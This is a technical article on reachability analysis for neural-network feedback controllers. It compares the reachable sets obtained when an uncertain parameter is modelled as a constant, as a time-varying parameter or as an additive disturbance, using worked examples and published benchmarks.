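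A bound on how fast the result changes with the parameter makes it possible to get a guaranteed enclosure from samples. In this loop, x(4) = (1 − b)⁴ changes by at most 0.5 per unit of b. If the engineer tests 11 evenly spaced gains instead of random ones, every possible gain is within 0.05 of a tested one, so enlarging the sampled interval by 0.025 on each side gives the enclosure [−0.025, 0.0875]. With 101 gains, the enclosure shrinks to [−0.0025, 0.065]. For a real neural network, this kind of bound, called a Lipschitz constant, is hard to get. Lew and Pavone point out that tight upper bounds take a lot of computation, and that the faster sampling-based estimates are not guaranteed to be upper bounds. Loose bounds are valid but can make the enlarged set too big to prove anything.

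A single simulated run that hits the obstacle with an allowed constant θ proves that the loop is unsafe. In *Inner and Outer Reachability for the Verification of Control Systems*, Goubault and Putot (2019) go further and compute intervals of states that the system can certainly reach. For constant parameters, they enclose both the state at the midpoint of the parameter range and the derivative of the state with respect to the parameter.

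In the unknown-gain loop, x(4) is about 0.041 at b = 0.55, the middle of the cell [0.5, 0.6], and changes by at least 0.256 per unit of b across the cell. The loop can therefore reach every value from 0.028 to 0.054, which is within the true interval [0.0256, 0.0625]. On the full range of gains, the method yields nothing because the derivative changes sign at b = 1. Goubault and Putot applied the method to a car with two uncertain constant controller gains, and proved that for some allowed gains and starting states the car comes within 0.05 of its target position in under 4 seconds.

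## Treating the parameter as a disturbance

An engineer who cannot keep track of an unknown constant can let it vary over time instead. The analysis remains sound but becomes less accurate. Two methods of doing this are both called treating the parameter as a disturbance, but the reachable sets they produce can differ greatly in size.

In the varying-parameter model, θ appears in the same position in the equation as before, for example as a coefficient of the control input. Its effect therefore scales with the term it multiplies.

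The other way replaces θ with a fixed nominal value θ₀ and adds an unknown term to make up for the error:

x(k+1) = f(x(k), θ₀) + w(k), with w(k) in W

The new term w is an *additive disturbance*, meaning that its bound W does not depend on the current state or input. W must therefore contain f(x, θ) − f(x, θ₀) for every allowed θ and every state x that the loop can reach, so a bound large enough for the worst state is used at every state.

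### Linear plants with a changing matrix

For a linear plant whose matrix A(t) changes during the run, another matrix Φ(t) takes the place of the exponential e^(At). The *Peano-Baker series* gives it as

Φ(t) = I + ∫ A(σ₁) dσ₁ + ∫∫ A(σ₁)·A(σ₂) dσ₂ dσ₁ + …

where the integrals run over all moments with t ≥ σ₁ ≥ σ₂ ≥ … ≥ 0. Each term adds up products of the matrices at successively earlier moments. If A is constant, every product of i matrices is Aⁱ, and the series becomes the usual one for e^(At).

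Althoff, Le Guernic and Krogh (2011), in *Reachable Set Computation for Uncertain Time-Varying Linear Systems*, turn this series into an algorithm. Let S be the set of allowed matrices. The method first cuts the elapsed time into k short pieces, so that the integrals become sums of products. All one knows about the factors is that each lies in S, so a product of i factors lies in Sⁱ, the set of all products of i separately chosen members of S. There are about kⁱ/i! ways to pick i moments in order, and each product carries the weight (t/k)ⁱ. The weights therefore add up to tⁱ/i! as the pieces become shorter, and Φ(t) must lie in

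M(t) = I + t·CH(S) + (t²/2)·CH(S²) + (t³/6)·CH(S³) + …

where CH is the convex hull and a sum of sets contains every sum of their members. The program computes the first few terms and encloses all the others in one interval matrix.

As Althoff and colleagues point out in a footnote, Sⁱ is larger than the set of powers Aⁱ of single matrices. A plant with two states shows by how much:

ẋ₁ = (1 − s)·x₂, ẋ₂ = s·x₁, with s in [0, 1]

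The square of the plant's matrix is s(1 − s) times the identity, so no entry exceeds 0.25. If s can differ between the two factors, the top left entry of the product can be as large as 1. This entry is the effect of x₁ on itself through x₂. A large s strengthens the effect of x₁ on x₂ in the first step, and a small s strengthens the effect of x₂ on x₁ in the second. A varying s can maximize both effects by being 1 in the first step and 0 in the second, while a constant s can't.

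Starting from x₁ = 1 and x₂ = 0, the largest x₁ after one time unit is about 1.128 with a constant s (at s = 0.5) and 1.25 with a varying one (switching from 1 to 0 halfway). The set M(1) allows about 1.543 because it also relaxes a second constraint. In a real run, the matrix at a given moment is the later factor in some products and the earlier factor in others, and it must be the same matrix in all of them. M(t) allows the factors to be chosen independently for each product.

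Short time steps remove this second loss. The algorithm computes M(r) for a step of length r and multiplies by it at every step. This recursion gave too loose a bound for a constant matrix, but here the matrix may change between steps. As r shrinks, the bound on x₁ approaches 1.25, the correct value for a varying s, and never falls to 1.128. In practice, as Althoff and colleagues note, order reduction leaves an error that does not go to zero.

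The shape of S also matters. In the five-state example, one uncertain factor shifts nine matrix entries together. A *matrix zonotope*, which is a center matrix plus multiples of fixed matrices, can represent this dependence. An interval matrix lets the nine entries vary separately, so it gives visibly larger reachable sets. The matrix zonotope version took 0.16 seconds for 100 steps. For 100 states, the computation took 3.6 seconds with interval matrices and 99 seconds with matrix zonotopes that had four uncertain factors.

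The method treats an uncertain input matrix more coarsely. It replaces B(t)·u(t) with the set of all products of an allowed B and an allowed u, and adds this set to the equation at every moment. This is harmless if u is an external signal, but in a neural feedback loop u depends on the state, and the replacement discards that dependence. In the second step of the unknown-gain loop, the result is again [−1.25, 1.25], five times as wide as the varying gain allows. It is better to substitute the controller first, so that the uncertain factor (1 − b) multiplies the state.

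### Nonlinear plants and differential inclusions

For a nonlinear plant ẋ = f(x, θ(t)), there is generally no matrix that maps starting states to later states. One can instead write the plant as a *differential inclusion*, which assigns to each state a set of possible velocities:

ẋ ∈ f(x, Θ)

A run may choose any velocity from this set at any moment. Rungger and Zamani (2018), in *Accurate reachability analysis of uncertain nonlinear systems*, enclose the inclusion over each short time step in a simpler one:

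ẋ ∈ A·(x − x̄) + f(x̄, Θ) + [−e, e]

Here x̄ is a point near the middle of the current set, and A is the slope of f with respect to the state at that point. The set f(x̄, Θ) contains the velocities that the parameter can cause at x̄. The box [−e, e] covers the errors from the curvature of f and from the change of its slope with θ. Both errors vanish at x̄ and grow with the distance from it, so small sets of states allow a small e. If a trial value of e is too small, the algorithm splits the current set of states and tries again. Rungger and Zamani prove that the computed set comes as close to the true one as the user wants, under assumptions about the smoothness of f and the accuracy of the subroutines.

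Earlier methods linearized f in the parameter too, which can make the computed reachable set much too large. In one example, ẋ = 1/(1 + θ²) with θ in [−1, 1] and x(0) = 0. The velocity is always between 0.5 and 1, so the reachable set at time 1 is [0.5, 1]. The slope with respect to θ is zero at θ = 0, so linearizing there treats the velocity as 1 for every θ and allows for an error of up to 1 in either direction, which gives [0, 2]. Using the set of velocities directly gives the correct set, [0.5, 1].

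If θ were constant, one could also repair the straight-line method by cutting its range into small cells. Their other example shows why this does not work for a varying parameter:

ẋ₁ = 1, ẋ₂ = x₁·θ, starting from (−1, 0), with θ in [−1, 1]

The first state is a clock that runs from −1 to 1 in two time units. In the first half, a positive θ pushes x₂ down, and in the second half it pushes x₂ up by the same amount. Any constant θ therefore brings x₂ back to 0. If θ can change sign halfway, x₂ can end anywhere in [−1, 1]. Analyzing the θ ranges [−1, 0] and [0, 1] separately and taking the union of the results gives only [−0.5, 0.5], which misses half of the reachable values.

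### The whole model error as one added term

Rungger and Zamani's inclusion already contains a term, f(x̄, Θ) + [−e, e], that does not depend on x. The algorithm recomputes this term for each time step and each piece of the state set, so its size varies with the plant's behavior, whereas the additive model uses one set W for the whole run.

Suppose a vehicle has a mass m between 0.9 and 1.1 kg and its motor can push with up to 10 newtons in either direction. Its acceleration is F/m. With a nominal mass of 1 kg, the model becomes

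acceleration = F + w, where w = F·(1/m − 1)

The factor 1/m − 1 lies between −0.091 and 0.111. The error w is therefore at most 1.11 m/s² in size, and the additive model lets w take any value from −1.11 to 1.11 at any moment.

At full force, the additive model is almost right. The real acceleration at 10 newtons is between 9.09 and 11.11 m/s², and the model allows 8.89 to 11.11. At 1 newton, the real error is at most 0.11 m/s², a tenth of what the model allows. At zero force there is no error, because a vehicle at rest stays at rest whatever its mass. The model still lets it accelerate at 1.11 m/s², which would move it 2.2 meters in two seconds. A controller usually commands small forces near its target, so the model overestimates the error most where the engineer often needs the tightest bounds.

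Choosing the nominal value more carefully helps only a little. The midpoint of the range of 1/m is about 1.01, and using it as the nominal value reduces the bound on w from 1.11 to about 1.01.

The bound also depends on a limit on the force, such as the 10 newtons at which a motor saturates. If nothing limits the network's output, the engineer has to bound it over all states the loop can reach, but the analysis is supposed to find those states. Engineers usually assume a region, compute W for it, and check that every reachable set stays inside. If a set leaves the region, the engineer has to try a larger one. That increases W, which enlarges the reachable sets, so the search may never succeed.

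In return, the additive model covers more than the uncertain mass. Its proof holds for any effect that changes the acceleration by no more than the bound, including a gust of wind while the motor is off. If the engineer does not know where the model error comes from, there may be no parameter to put in the equation, and the engineer may only be able to get a bound on the total error from measurements.

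### Three models of the unknown gain

With a nominal gain of 1, the unknown-gain loop becomes

x(k+1) = x(k) + u(k) + w(k), where w(k) = (b − 1)·u(k)

Since u = −x, the first two terms cancel and the next state is simply w(k). The state starts at 1, so assume that |x| never exceeds 1. Then |w| is at most 0.5, and every later state lies in [−0.5, 0.5], which confirms the assumption. The following table compares the exact reachable sets of the three models:

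| Model | Next state | Set at step 2 | Set at step 4 | Width at step 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Constant gain | (1 − b)·x(k) | [0, 0.25] | [0, 0.0625] | 0.0625 |
| Varying gain | (1 − b(k))·x(k) | [−0.25, 0.25] | [−0.0625, 0.0625] | 0.125 |
| Additive disturbance | w(k), at most 0.5 in size | [−0.5, 0.5] | [−0.5, 0.5] | 1 |

Letting the gain vary doubles the width of the interval at step 4, and replacing the varying gain with an additive disturbance widens it by a further factor of eight. The constant-gain and varying-gain models both show the cart approaching its target, because the error shrinks with the distance. Under the additive model the interval never shrinks, because the cart may receive a new push of 0.5 at every step, even when it is at its target and the controller commands no move.

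Most of the loss in this loop therefore comes from making the error additive, not from letting it vary. An engineer can prove that x(2) stays above −0.3 with a varying gain, but not with the additive disturbance.

Using a smaller W for later steps would fix this. After the first step |x| is at most 0.5, so the next error is at most 0.25, the one after that 0.125, and so on. Recomputing the bound at every step gives exactly the sets for the varying gain. The sets match exactly because the nominal gain of 1 makes the nominal next state zero. With a nominal gain of 0.8, the nominal next state is 0.2·x(1), which lies in [−0.1, 0.1], and the error lies in [−0.35, 0.35]. Adding the two intervals gives [−0.45, 0.45] at step 2 instead of [−0.25, 0.25]. The result is too wide because it adds the nominal next state from one end of the range of x(1) to an error that can only occur at the other end.

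### Disturbances in neural feedback loops

The additive form is popular despite its drawbacks. It adds no coordinate to the state, which matters for grids and for any method that splits boxes. The next set depends only on the current set and on W, so a tool can work step by step and discard earlier sets. Tools written for fully known plants can also use this form, since they only need to enlarge each new set by W.

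The method of Everett and colleagues shows how little extra work this can take. Their plant has known matrices A and B, which may change with time on a known schedule, and a noise term with known bounds that takes a new value at every step. An uncertain gain in B therefore has to go into the noise. For the current set of states, the method first finds two linear functions of the measurement, one below and one above the network's output. It substitutes these into the plant's equation, so that the command remains tied to the state within the step. The bound on the next state in any direction is then the maximum of a linear function over the current set plus a constant, and the worst-case noise is part of that constant. (The printed formula picks the upper or lower noise bound by a sign that involves B. This must be a slip, because the noise does not pass through B.)

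For the unknown-gain loop, a user of this method would enter B = 1 and a noise of up to 0.5. Even with a perfect bound on the network, the user would get [−0.5, 0.5] at every step. The noise bounds may differ from step to step, so the user could enter the shrinking values 0.5, 0.25 and 0.125, but to justify them the user must already have bounded the state at each step.

*Closing the Loop* (Akinwande, Kochenderfer and Barrett, 2026) represents all steps of the loop as one large computational graph, with a copy of the controller and the plant for each step. Its algorithm, CLIPPER, computes linear bounds through the whole graph, which preserves dependencies between steps that a sequence of boxes would lose. If the bounds are too loose, CLIPPER splits the problem into cases. Each step has its own additive disturbance input, so the analysis treats a constant error as if it could change at every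 step. Connecting all steps to a single input would model a constant additive error.

In such a method, the disturbance adds no states, but it adds as many inputs per step as the plant has states. For 12 states and 20 steps, that makes 240 disturbance inputs, while one unknown constant would need only one input.

Other tools accept a disturbance anywhere in the plant's equations, including where it multiplies other terms. *Contraction-Guided Adaptive Partitioning for Reachability Analysis of Neural Network Controlled Systems* (Harapanahalli, Jafarpour and Coogan, 2023) studies ẋ = f(x, u, w(t)), where u is the network's output and w(t) can be any piecewise continuous function within its range. An uncertain gain can therefore be modeled directly as w, which gives the varying-parameter model without requiring an additive bound.

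Their method follows only the lower and upper corners of a box. It uses a *mixed-monotone* decomposition, which rewrites f to separate the influences that raise a coordinate's rate of change from those that lower it. Each corner then moves with the worst combination for its own bound. For a plant with n states, this gives a system of 2n ordinary differential equations, and simulating that system once bounds the whole reachable set.

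A version of the cart with continuous feedback, ẋ = −b(t)·x, is simple enough to solve by hand. As long as x is positive, the lower end of the reachable interval follows ẋ = −1.5·x and the upper end follows ẋ = −0.5·x. If x starts at 1, the interval at time 1 is [0.22, 0.61], and it shrinks toward zero. The additive version, ẋ = −x + w with |w| at most 0.5, gives [0.05, 0.68] at time 1 and approaches [−0.5, 0.5].

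Harapanahalli and colleagues keep the boxes tight by splitting them where and when they grow fastest. The method splits only the states, and every piece keeps the full range of w. Unlike dividing θ into cells, this is sound for a disturbance that varies. On one benchmark, their sets were 33 percent more accurate than those of the best earlier splitting methods and took a quarter of the time to compute. The splitting also works with other tools for the plant, such as Flow* or CORA, if they accept intervals for the state, the input and the disturbance.

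Controller design methods often use an additive disturbance set but adapt it to the region of the state space. *Learning Neural Network Safe Tracking Controllers from Backward Reachable Sets* (2025) linearizes the plant around a reference path. For each step, it computes a set that covers both the disturbance and the linearization error within a box around the path. A smaller box gives a smaller error, so the method adjusts the boxes while it computes the sets from which the system can safely continue.

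Fang, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *GPU-Parallel Linearization Error Bounds for Real-Time Robust Optimal Control*, go a step further and let the disturbance scale with the state:

x(k+1) = f(x(k), u(k)) + E(x(k))·w(k), with every entry of w(k) in [−1, 1]

The unknown-gain loop fits this form with x + u as the known part and E(x) = 0.5·x. The known part is zero, so the next state is 0.5·x(k)·w(k), which is exactly the varying-gain model. A scaled disturbance can therefore avoid the loss that a fixed bound causes, but it still takes a new value at every step.

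Their method designs a feedback policy rather than verifying a given neural controller, though the plant model may itself be a neural network. It computes error bounds near the planned path, which are much tighter than a single bound for the whole state space would be. The bounds are differentiable, so the planner can calculate how a small change of path would change them and steer toward paths with less error. For the vehicle with the uncertain mass, such a bound would lead the planner to choose gentler forces. The method handled systems with up to 168 states and recomputed its plans up to 67 times per second.

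In *Parallel Differentiable Reachability for Learning and Planning* (Shen and Chou, 2026), the "disturbance radius" is the size of a box of possible starting states, not a bound on something that acts at every step. The planner draws a new box each time it replans, but no further disturbance enters within a plan. An uncertain mass acts throughout the plan, so a box around the start does not by itself account for it. The guarantees are for the learned model of the plant, and Shen and Chou suggest adding measured bounds on the model's error to the reachable sets.

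Such additions are attractive because the method is fast. For six coupled quadrotors with 72 states in total, it computed reachable sets over 100 steps in about 0.2 seconds on one graphics card. Because the sets are differentiable, training can also penalize large ones.

The same tool already treats the motor command as a constant unknown instead of a disturbance. The command is uncertain but constant between two readings by the network, so Shen and Chou add it to the state as a coordinate with derivative zero. An uncertain mass could be added in the same way, and the tool would keep its coordinate when the network issues the next command.

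## How much larger the reachable set becomes

In the unknown-gain loop, letting the gain vary doubles the width of the reachable interval at steps 2 and 4 but doesn't change it at steps 1 and 3. In some other loops, there is no difference at any step, while in others the difference grows throughout the run. The size of the difference depends most on whether raising the parameter always moves the quantity of interest in the same direction.

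### Loops whose extremes come from a constant parameter

The two models always give the same reachable set after one discrete step. Over longer runs, they still give the same minimum and maximum values of each state coordinate if the loop is *monotone*, meaning that raising the parameter or any coordinate of the current state never lowers any coordinate of the next state.

A run that holds θ at the top of its range stays at least as high in every coordinate as any run that starts from the same state and varies θ. This is true after one step because its parameter was at least as large. At each later step, its state and parameter are both at least as large, so the same ordering holds. The same argument with θ at the bottom of its range gives the lower limits. The smallest box around C(k) is therefore also the smallest box around V(k), and two simulations are enough to find it. If the starting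 set is a box, one simulation starts from its highest corner and the other from its lowest.

In Lew and Pavone's system x(k+1) = θ·x(k), with θ equal to 1 or 2, the next state increases with both θ and x(k) when x(k) is positive. The set reachable with constant θ, {1, 4}, therefore has the same endpoints as the set reachable with time-varying θ, {1, 2, 4}.

In continuous time the condition is slightly weaker. A coordinate's rate of change must not fall when the parameter or another coordinate rises, but it may depend on the coordinate's own value in any way. For a linear plant ẋ = Ax, this means that A is a *Metzler matrix*, one with no negative entries off its main diagonal. *Delay Independent Safe Control with Neural Networks* (2025) uses such matrices to certify neural feedback loops with time delays and interval uncertainties. Suppose a loop has no delays, its state never becomes negative,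 and no entry of its changing matrix ever exceeds the matching entry of one fixed Metzler matrix. Then the state of the fixed loop stays at or above that of the changing loop, so a single constant worst case covers every way the matrix can vary.

The two models can give the same range for each state variable but different reachable sets. Suppose a cart of mass 1 starts at rest and feels an unknown push between 0 and 1. After one time unit, its velocity is between 0 and 1 and its position between 0 and 0.5 under both models. With a constant push, the position is always half the velocity, so the reachable set is a line segment. With a varying push, a velocity of 0.5 can go with any position from 0.125, if the push comes late, to 0.375, if it comes early. Any limit on position alone that holds under one model also holds under the other, but a limit on position minus half the velocity may hold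 only for a constant push. The same can happen with a limit on the distance between two vehicles that feel the same unknown headwind.

### How corrective feedback breaks monotonicity

A controller that corrects errors tends to break this property. In the unknown-gain loop, the next state is (1 − b)·x. If b is above 1, the cart overshoots, so a higher x leads to a lower next x. A higher gain also lowers the next state when x is positive but raises it when x is negative.

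If the gain b could only be between 0.5 and 1, the cart would never cross its target. Raising b would then never raise the next state, so both models would give [0, 0.0625] at step 4. With continuous feedback, ẋ = −b(t)·x, the cart never crosses the target even with gains up to 1.5, so constant and varying gains give the same interval at time 1, [0.22, 0.61].

Most machines have at least a position and a velocity, and in such systems even continuous feedback breaks monotonicity. A higher velocity makes the position rise faster. For the loop to be monotone, a higher position would also have to raise the acceleration or leave it unchanged, but a controller that holds a position has to lower the acceleration when the position rises. Flipping the sign of one coordinate does not help, because it reverses both influences.

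The worst-case gain for such a loop is high while the command pushes the machine toward the obstacle and low while the command pulls it away. As the machine swings around its target, the command changes sign, so the worst-case gain keeps switching between its maximum and minimum, which a constant gain cannot do.

### An unknown push on a linear loop

For a linear loop with an unknown input, one can calculate the difference exactly. Let d(t) be the input, with a size of at most r, and let y be the output of interest, such as a position. The *impulse response* g(s) is the output s time units after a short kick of unit strength. The input's contribution to the output at time t is the sum of the responses to all earlier kicks:

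y(t) = ∫ g(s)·d(t − s) ds, with s running from 0 to t

The starting state and any known inputs add the same term under both models. If d is constant, it comes out of the integral, and its largest possible contribution is r·|∫ g(s) ds|. If d can vary, its worst value at time τ is +r when g(t − τ) is positive and −r when it is negative. The effects of d at different times then never cancel, and its contribution reaches r·∫ |g(s)| ds.

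Let P be the area of g above zero up to time t, and N the area below zero. A constant input moves the output by at most r·|P − N|, and a varying one by at most r·(P + N). The two bounds are equal only if g has not changed sign by time t.

In discrete time, sums replace the integrals. If the gain in the cart example is known but an unknown push w of size at most r acts at every step, the position follows x(k+1) = (1 − b)·x(k) + w(k). With b = 0.6, a unit push at one step shifts the following positions by 1, 0.4, 0.16 and so on. These shifts are all positive, so after many steps a constant push and a varying one can each move the cart by up to 1.67r. With b = 1.4, the shifts are 1, −0.4, 0.16 and so on. A varying push can still move the cart by up to 1.67r, but a constant push can move it by only 0.71r because the shifts alternate in sign and partly cancel.

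The next loop has a mass of 1, and its controller uses the two ReLU neurons from the unknown-gain loop, with x + 2ζx′ as their input instead of x. The network's command is then −x − 2ζx′, and if it updates continuously, the loop becomes

x″ + 2ζx′ + x = d, with |d| ≤ 1, starting at rest

The damping ratio ζ measures how quickly oscillations die out. For ζ below 1, the impulse response is

g(t) = e^(−ζt)·sin(ωt)/ω, with ω = √(1 − ζ²)

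This is a series of half-waves, each lasting π/ω. Each has the shape of the one before it, turned upside down and scaled by

q = exp(−πζ/√(1 − ζ²))

If the first half-wave has area A, the next ones have areas −qA, q²A, −q³A and so on. These areas sum to A/(1 + q). The sum must equal 1, because a constant push of 1 eventually holds the mass at x = 1, where the controller pushes back equally hard. So A = 1 + q.

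A constant push moves the mass furthest at the end of the first half-wave, before the negative area starts to cancel the positive one, and this peak is 1 + q. For a varying push, all areas count as positive, so the sum is A·(1 + q + q² + …) = (1 + q)/(1 − q).

| Damping ratio ζ | q | Peak, constant push | Peak, varying push | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.969 | 1.97 | 63.7 | 32.3 |
| 0.1 | 0.729 | 1.73 | 6.39 | 3.69 |
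| 0.2 | 0.527 | 1.53 | 3.22 | 2.11 |
| 0.5 | 0.163 | 1.16 | 1.39 | 1.19 |
| 1 or more | none | 1 | 1 | 1 |

When ζ is 1 or more, the mass does not oscillate, g stays positive, and the two models give the same result. As the damping approaches zero, the constant peak approaches 2, while the varying peak grows without limit, roughly as 2/(πζ). Real systems can have very little damping. Althoff and colleagues analyze a model of an electrical transmission line whose least damped oscillation has a damping ratio of 0.016. A single oscillation with that ratio would have a constant peak of 1.95 and a varying peak of 39.8.

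Late in the run, the two reachable sets differ by more than the ratio of their peaks suggests. By then, the mass has settled under any constant push, at a displacement of at most 1. With ζ = 0.1, the reachable set under a time-varying push still extends to almost 6.39 in both directions.

A few reversals of the push are enough to cover much of this range. With ζ = 0.1, a push of −1 for 3.16 time units takes the mass to −1.73. If the push then reverses to +1, the mass swings to 2.99. A second and third reversal at the same interval produce swings of size 3.91 and 4.58. A smooth sine wave of amplitude 1 at the right frequency also builds up an oscillation, with amplitude 5.03. The larger set computed with a time-varying model is therefore realistic if the unknown push comes from gusty wind or engine vibration. If the push comes from a constant slope or sensor offset, the machine cannot reach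 most of that set.

### An unknown stiffness

When the unknown quantity multiplies the state or the command, as a stiffness or a gain does, the gap can keep growing even if the uncertainty is small. Take the same mass without damping, and let the two neurons compute u = −x from the position alone. If the actuator delivers k times the command, with k between 0.9 and 1.1, the loop is

x″ = −k·x

The system behaves like a mass on a spring of unknown stiffness k. For any constant k, the energy x′²/2 + k·x²/2 never changes, so a mass that starts at rest at x = 1 stays between −1 and 1.

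If k can switch during the motion, the oscillation can grow. The mass starts at rest at distance a from the center and moves inward with k = 1.1, so it passes the center at speed a·√1.1. k then drops to 0.9, and the weaker spring lets the mass travel to a distance of a·√(1.1/0.9), or about 1.106a, before it stops. At that point k returns to 1.1. Repeating these two switches every half cycle multiplies the amplitude by 1.1/0.9, or about 1.22, per cycle and by about 7.4 over ten cycles. Raising the stiffness while the spring is fully stretched adds energy, and lowering it at the center removes none because the spring is relaxed there.

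The mass travels farthest over a half swing if k is as large as possible throughout the inward motion, so that the mass gains the most speed, and as small as possible throughout the outward motion, so that it loses the least. After ten cycles, the true reachable set for a varying gain therefore extends more than seven times as far as the one for a constant gain, although the gain is uncertain by only 10 percent.

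Damping shrinks both reachable sets but barely reduces the relative difference between them. With a damping ratio of 0.05, the amplitude after ten cycles is roughly 4 percent of its starting value if the stiffness is constant and 32 percent under the worst-case switching. Both amplitudes are small, so the difference may no longer matter for the proof.

The areas of an impulse response also help to estimate the effect of an uncertain coefficient. For a small deviation δ(s) of the parameter from its nominal value, the output changes by approximately

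∫ h(t, s)·δ(s) ds

where h(t, s) is the effect on the output at time t of a kick at time s, multiplied by how strongly the parameter acts at time s in the nominal run. A constant deviation of at most r changes the output by about r·|∫ h|, and a varying one by about r·∫ |h|. The function h can change sign because the loop oscillates, or because the command or state that the parameter multiplies changes sign.

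Both happen in the oscillator. For the position after one cycle of the nominal run, h changes sign every quarter cycle, and its positive and negative areas cancel exactly. A constant k therefore has no first-order effect on that position, whereas a varying k can move it by up to 0.2. For the largest position, the estimate of 1.2 is close to the exact growth factor of 1.22. The estimate needs only derivatives along one simulated run, so an engineer can also compute it for a loop with a large network. It is not a guarantee, because it ignores the curvature of the plant and the network.

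### Published measurements

Few papers give numbers for the effect. *Reachability Analysis Using Dissipation Inequalities for Uncertain Nonlinear Systems* (Yin, Packard and colleagues, 2018) comes close with a Van der Pol oscillator, a standard nonlinear test system with two states. An unknown constant between 0.4 and 1.6 multiplies one of its terms. The method bounds the reachable set using *integral quadratic constraints*, which are inequalities relating the signal entering an uncertain component to the signal leaving it.

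Yin and colleagues ran the analysis with two such constraints. The first applies only to a real constant. The second also allows any linear component that does not change over time and whose gain stays within the same limit, including one that delays or smooths its signal. At time 1.5, the first gives a bound of level 1.21 and the second gives 1.60. The level scales nearly with the square of the distance, so the second region has about 32 percent more area and extends about 15 percent further in every direction. This measures only part of the difference, because neither constraint covers a parameter that changes arbitrarily.

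In another example, Yin and colleagues model the inertia of a small remote-controlled aircraft as uncertain by about 10 percent and free to change during a 0.4-second run. They plot the resulting bound next to the bound for a known inertia, but they do not show the bound for an unknown constant inertia, which would be the natural assumption over so short a time.

*Reachability Analysis for Linear Systems with Uncertain Parameters using Polynomial Zonotopes* applies both models to a car that starts at 10 meters per second and turns at an unknown rate of up to a quarter turn per second in either direction. One figure shows the exact final set for a constant turning rate and two computed enclosures for a varying one, but the paper does not compare their sizes. The example is simple enough to do by hand.

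With a constant turning rate, the possible positions after one second form a curve. It runs from 6.37 meters ahead and 6.37 meters to the left, through the point 10 meters straight ahead, to 6.37 meters ahead and 6.37 meters to the right. With a varying rate, the positions fill a region, because the car can swerve one way and then back. For instance, it can end up only 9.51 meters straight ahead of its starting point. The region's area is infinitely larger than the curve's, which is zero, but the smallest box around the positions is the same under both models.

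After two seconds, the boxes differ too. The car can get at most 14.5 meters to the side with a constant turn rate, but 16.4 meters with a varying rate, by making a quarter turn in the first second and then driving straight. The parameter's effect changes sign because increasing the turn rate initially moves the car farther sideways, but turning too far past 90 degrees brings it back.

The computation took 0.25 seconds for two seconds of driving with a constant rate, and 4 seconds for one second of driving with a varying rate. The second run was shorter because the problem is harder.

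### The clamped beam and other paired benchmarks

The clamped beam of the ARCH competition, with its constant or varying load, is the clearest published pair. Althoff, Forets and colleagues (2025), in *ARCH-COMP25 Category Report*, plot the velocity under both loads but give no widths. The tools that solved the problem showed that the velocity stays below 76 in both cases, so the benchmark contains no property that separates the models. The run times, in seconds, do show a difference:

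| Number of states | Load | CORA | JuliaReach | JuliaReach, discrete time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | constant | 0.25 | 0.06 | 0.08 |
| 200 | varying | 0.61 | 2.92 | 0.09 |
| 1,000 | constant | 4.41 | 1.13 | 0.78 |
| 1,000 | varying | 7.50 | no result | 1.17 |
| 2,000 | constant | 49.9 | no result | 2.53 |
| 2,000 | varying | 93.7 | no result | 5.86 |

CORA took about twice as long with the varying load as with the constant one. For the smallest beam, JuliaReach needed time steps 70 times shorter and took almost 50 times as long. The difference was much smaller in discrete time, where the tool covers only the instants between fixed-length steps.

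The formula for a linear loop gives the expected widths. Because the beam starts at rest, its velocity under a constant load is proportional to that load. A 1 percent uncertainty in the load therefore makes the velocity uncertain by 1 percent of its nominal value. Whenever the nominal velocity is zero, the reachable velocity interval shrinks to a point.

A varying load does not allow this cancellation. In an ideal beam without damping, a pull on the free end sends a wave past the measuring point to the clamped end, where it reflects and the velocity it carries changes sign. The wave passes the measuring point again, reflects off the free end, and repeats the trip. The velocity's impulse response is therefore a series of equal pulses with signs +, −, −, +, +, −, − and so on. For a constant load, these pulses add up to 1, 0 or −1 at any time, so the uncertainty never exceeds 1 percent of the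 wave's velocity. For a varying load, each passage can add another 1 percent, reaching 10 percent after ten passages. The benchmark's beam has very little damping.

This growth is hard to see against the limit of 76 because the known part of the load is a hundred times larger than the uncertain part. An engineer who needs to know the velocity to within a few percent would notice the growth much sooner than one who checks a generous upper limit.

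Earlier competitions had a similar pair based on a part of the International Space Station, and a building model also came with both kinds of input. JuliaReach's *International Space Station* page describes a linear model with 270 states and three inputs, which are constant in one version and time-varying in the other. According to *CAFF Problem Instance*, a page on the cyber-physical systems research portal CPS-VO, the inputs lie in [0, 0.1], [0.8, 1] and [0.9, 1], and the task is to bound one output over 20 time units. The exact difference in that output's range can be calculated from the impulse response g for each input. Each input contributes half the width of its range times |∫ g| if it is constant, and times ∫ |g| if it varies over time. Althoff et al. (2024) report that the organizers removed the benchmark from the 2024 competition.

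### Why similar plots can mislead

Althoff and colleagues analyzed the same five-dimensional linear system in two papers. In both, an unknown parameter p between −1 and 1 shifts nine entries of the system's matrix by 0.1·p, and the inputs, time step and time horizon are the same. The parameter is constant in one paper but can change at any moment in the other. Both papers show the reachable sets only in plots, and two features of the example make it hard to learn much from comparing them.

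The first algorithm is for constant parameters, but its result also covers a p that jumps between steps. The comparison therefore measures only the effect of p changing within a step.

The system itself is also a mild test. Its first two states rotate around the origin while they decay. Without inputs, their distance from the origin changes at a relative rate of

−1 + 0.1·p·(1 + sin 2φ)

where φ is the direction of the state. The expression in parentheses is never negative, so p = 1 gives the slowest decay in every direction. Holding p at 1 is almost the worst case for the distance, and a varying p can hardly do more. What it can do is make the state rotate up to about 1.6 percent faster or slower on average, which a constant p practically cannot. The plots show the states reached at any time during the run, so a small shift in timing would barely be visible. Two similar pictures of this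 system would say little about a lightly damped machine.

A model that allows more behaviors can even produce a smaller computed set. Althoff and colleagues verified a truck's steering controller that changes its gains at certain speeds. The standard method follows each change separately and has to intersect the reachable set with the switching surface, which enlarges the computed set. They replaced the changes with uncertain time-varying parameters whose ranges cover all the gains that may be active at the time. This model includes behaviors the truck does not have, but the computed sets were much tighter in four of the truck's states, and the run took 38 seconds instead of 85. Only this version proved that the truck does not roll over. Comparing the sizes of the exact sets is therefore not enough to predict which computation will succeed, because errors from the set representation can outweigh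 the difference between the models.

### Measuring the difference for a neural controller

No published study appears to compare the sizes of the reachable sets for the same neural feedback loop with a constant and with a varying parameter. Neural examples usually use only one of these parameter models or assume the plant's parameters are known. For instance, Lew and Pavone's neural network example is a learned model of the plant in which only the starting state is uncertain.

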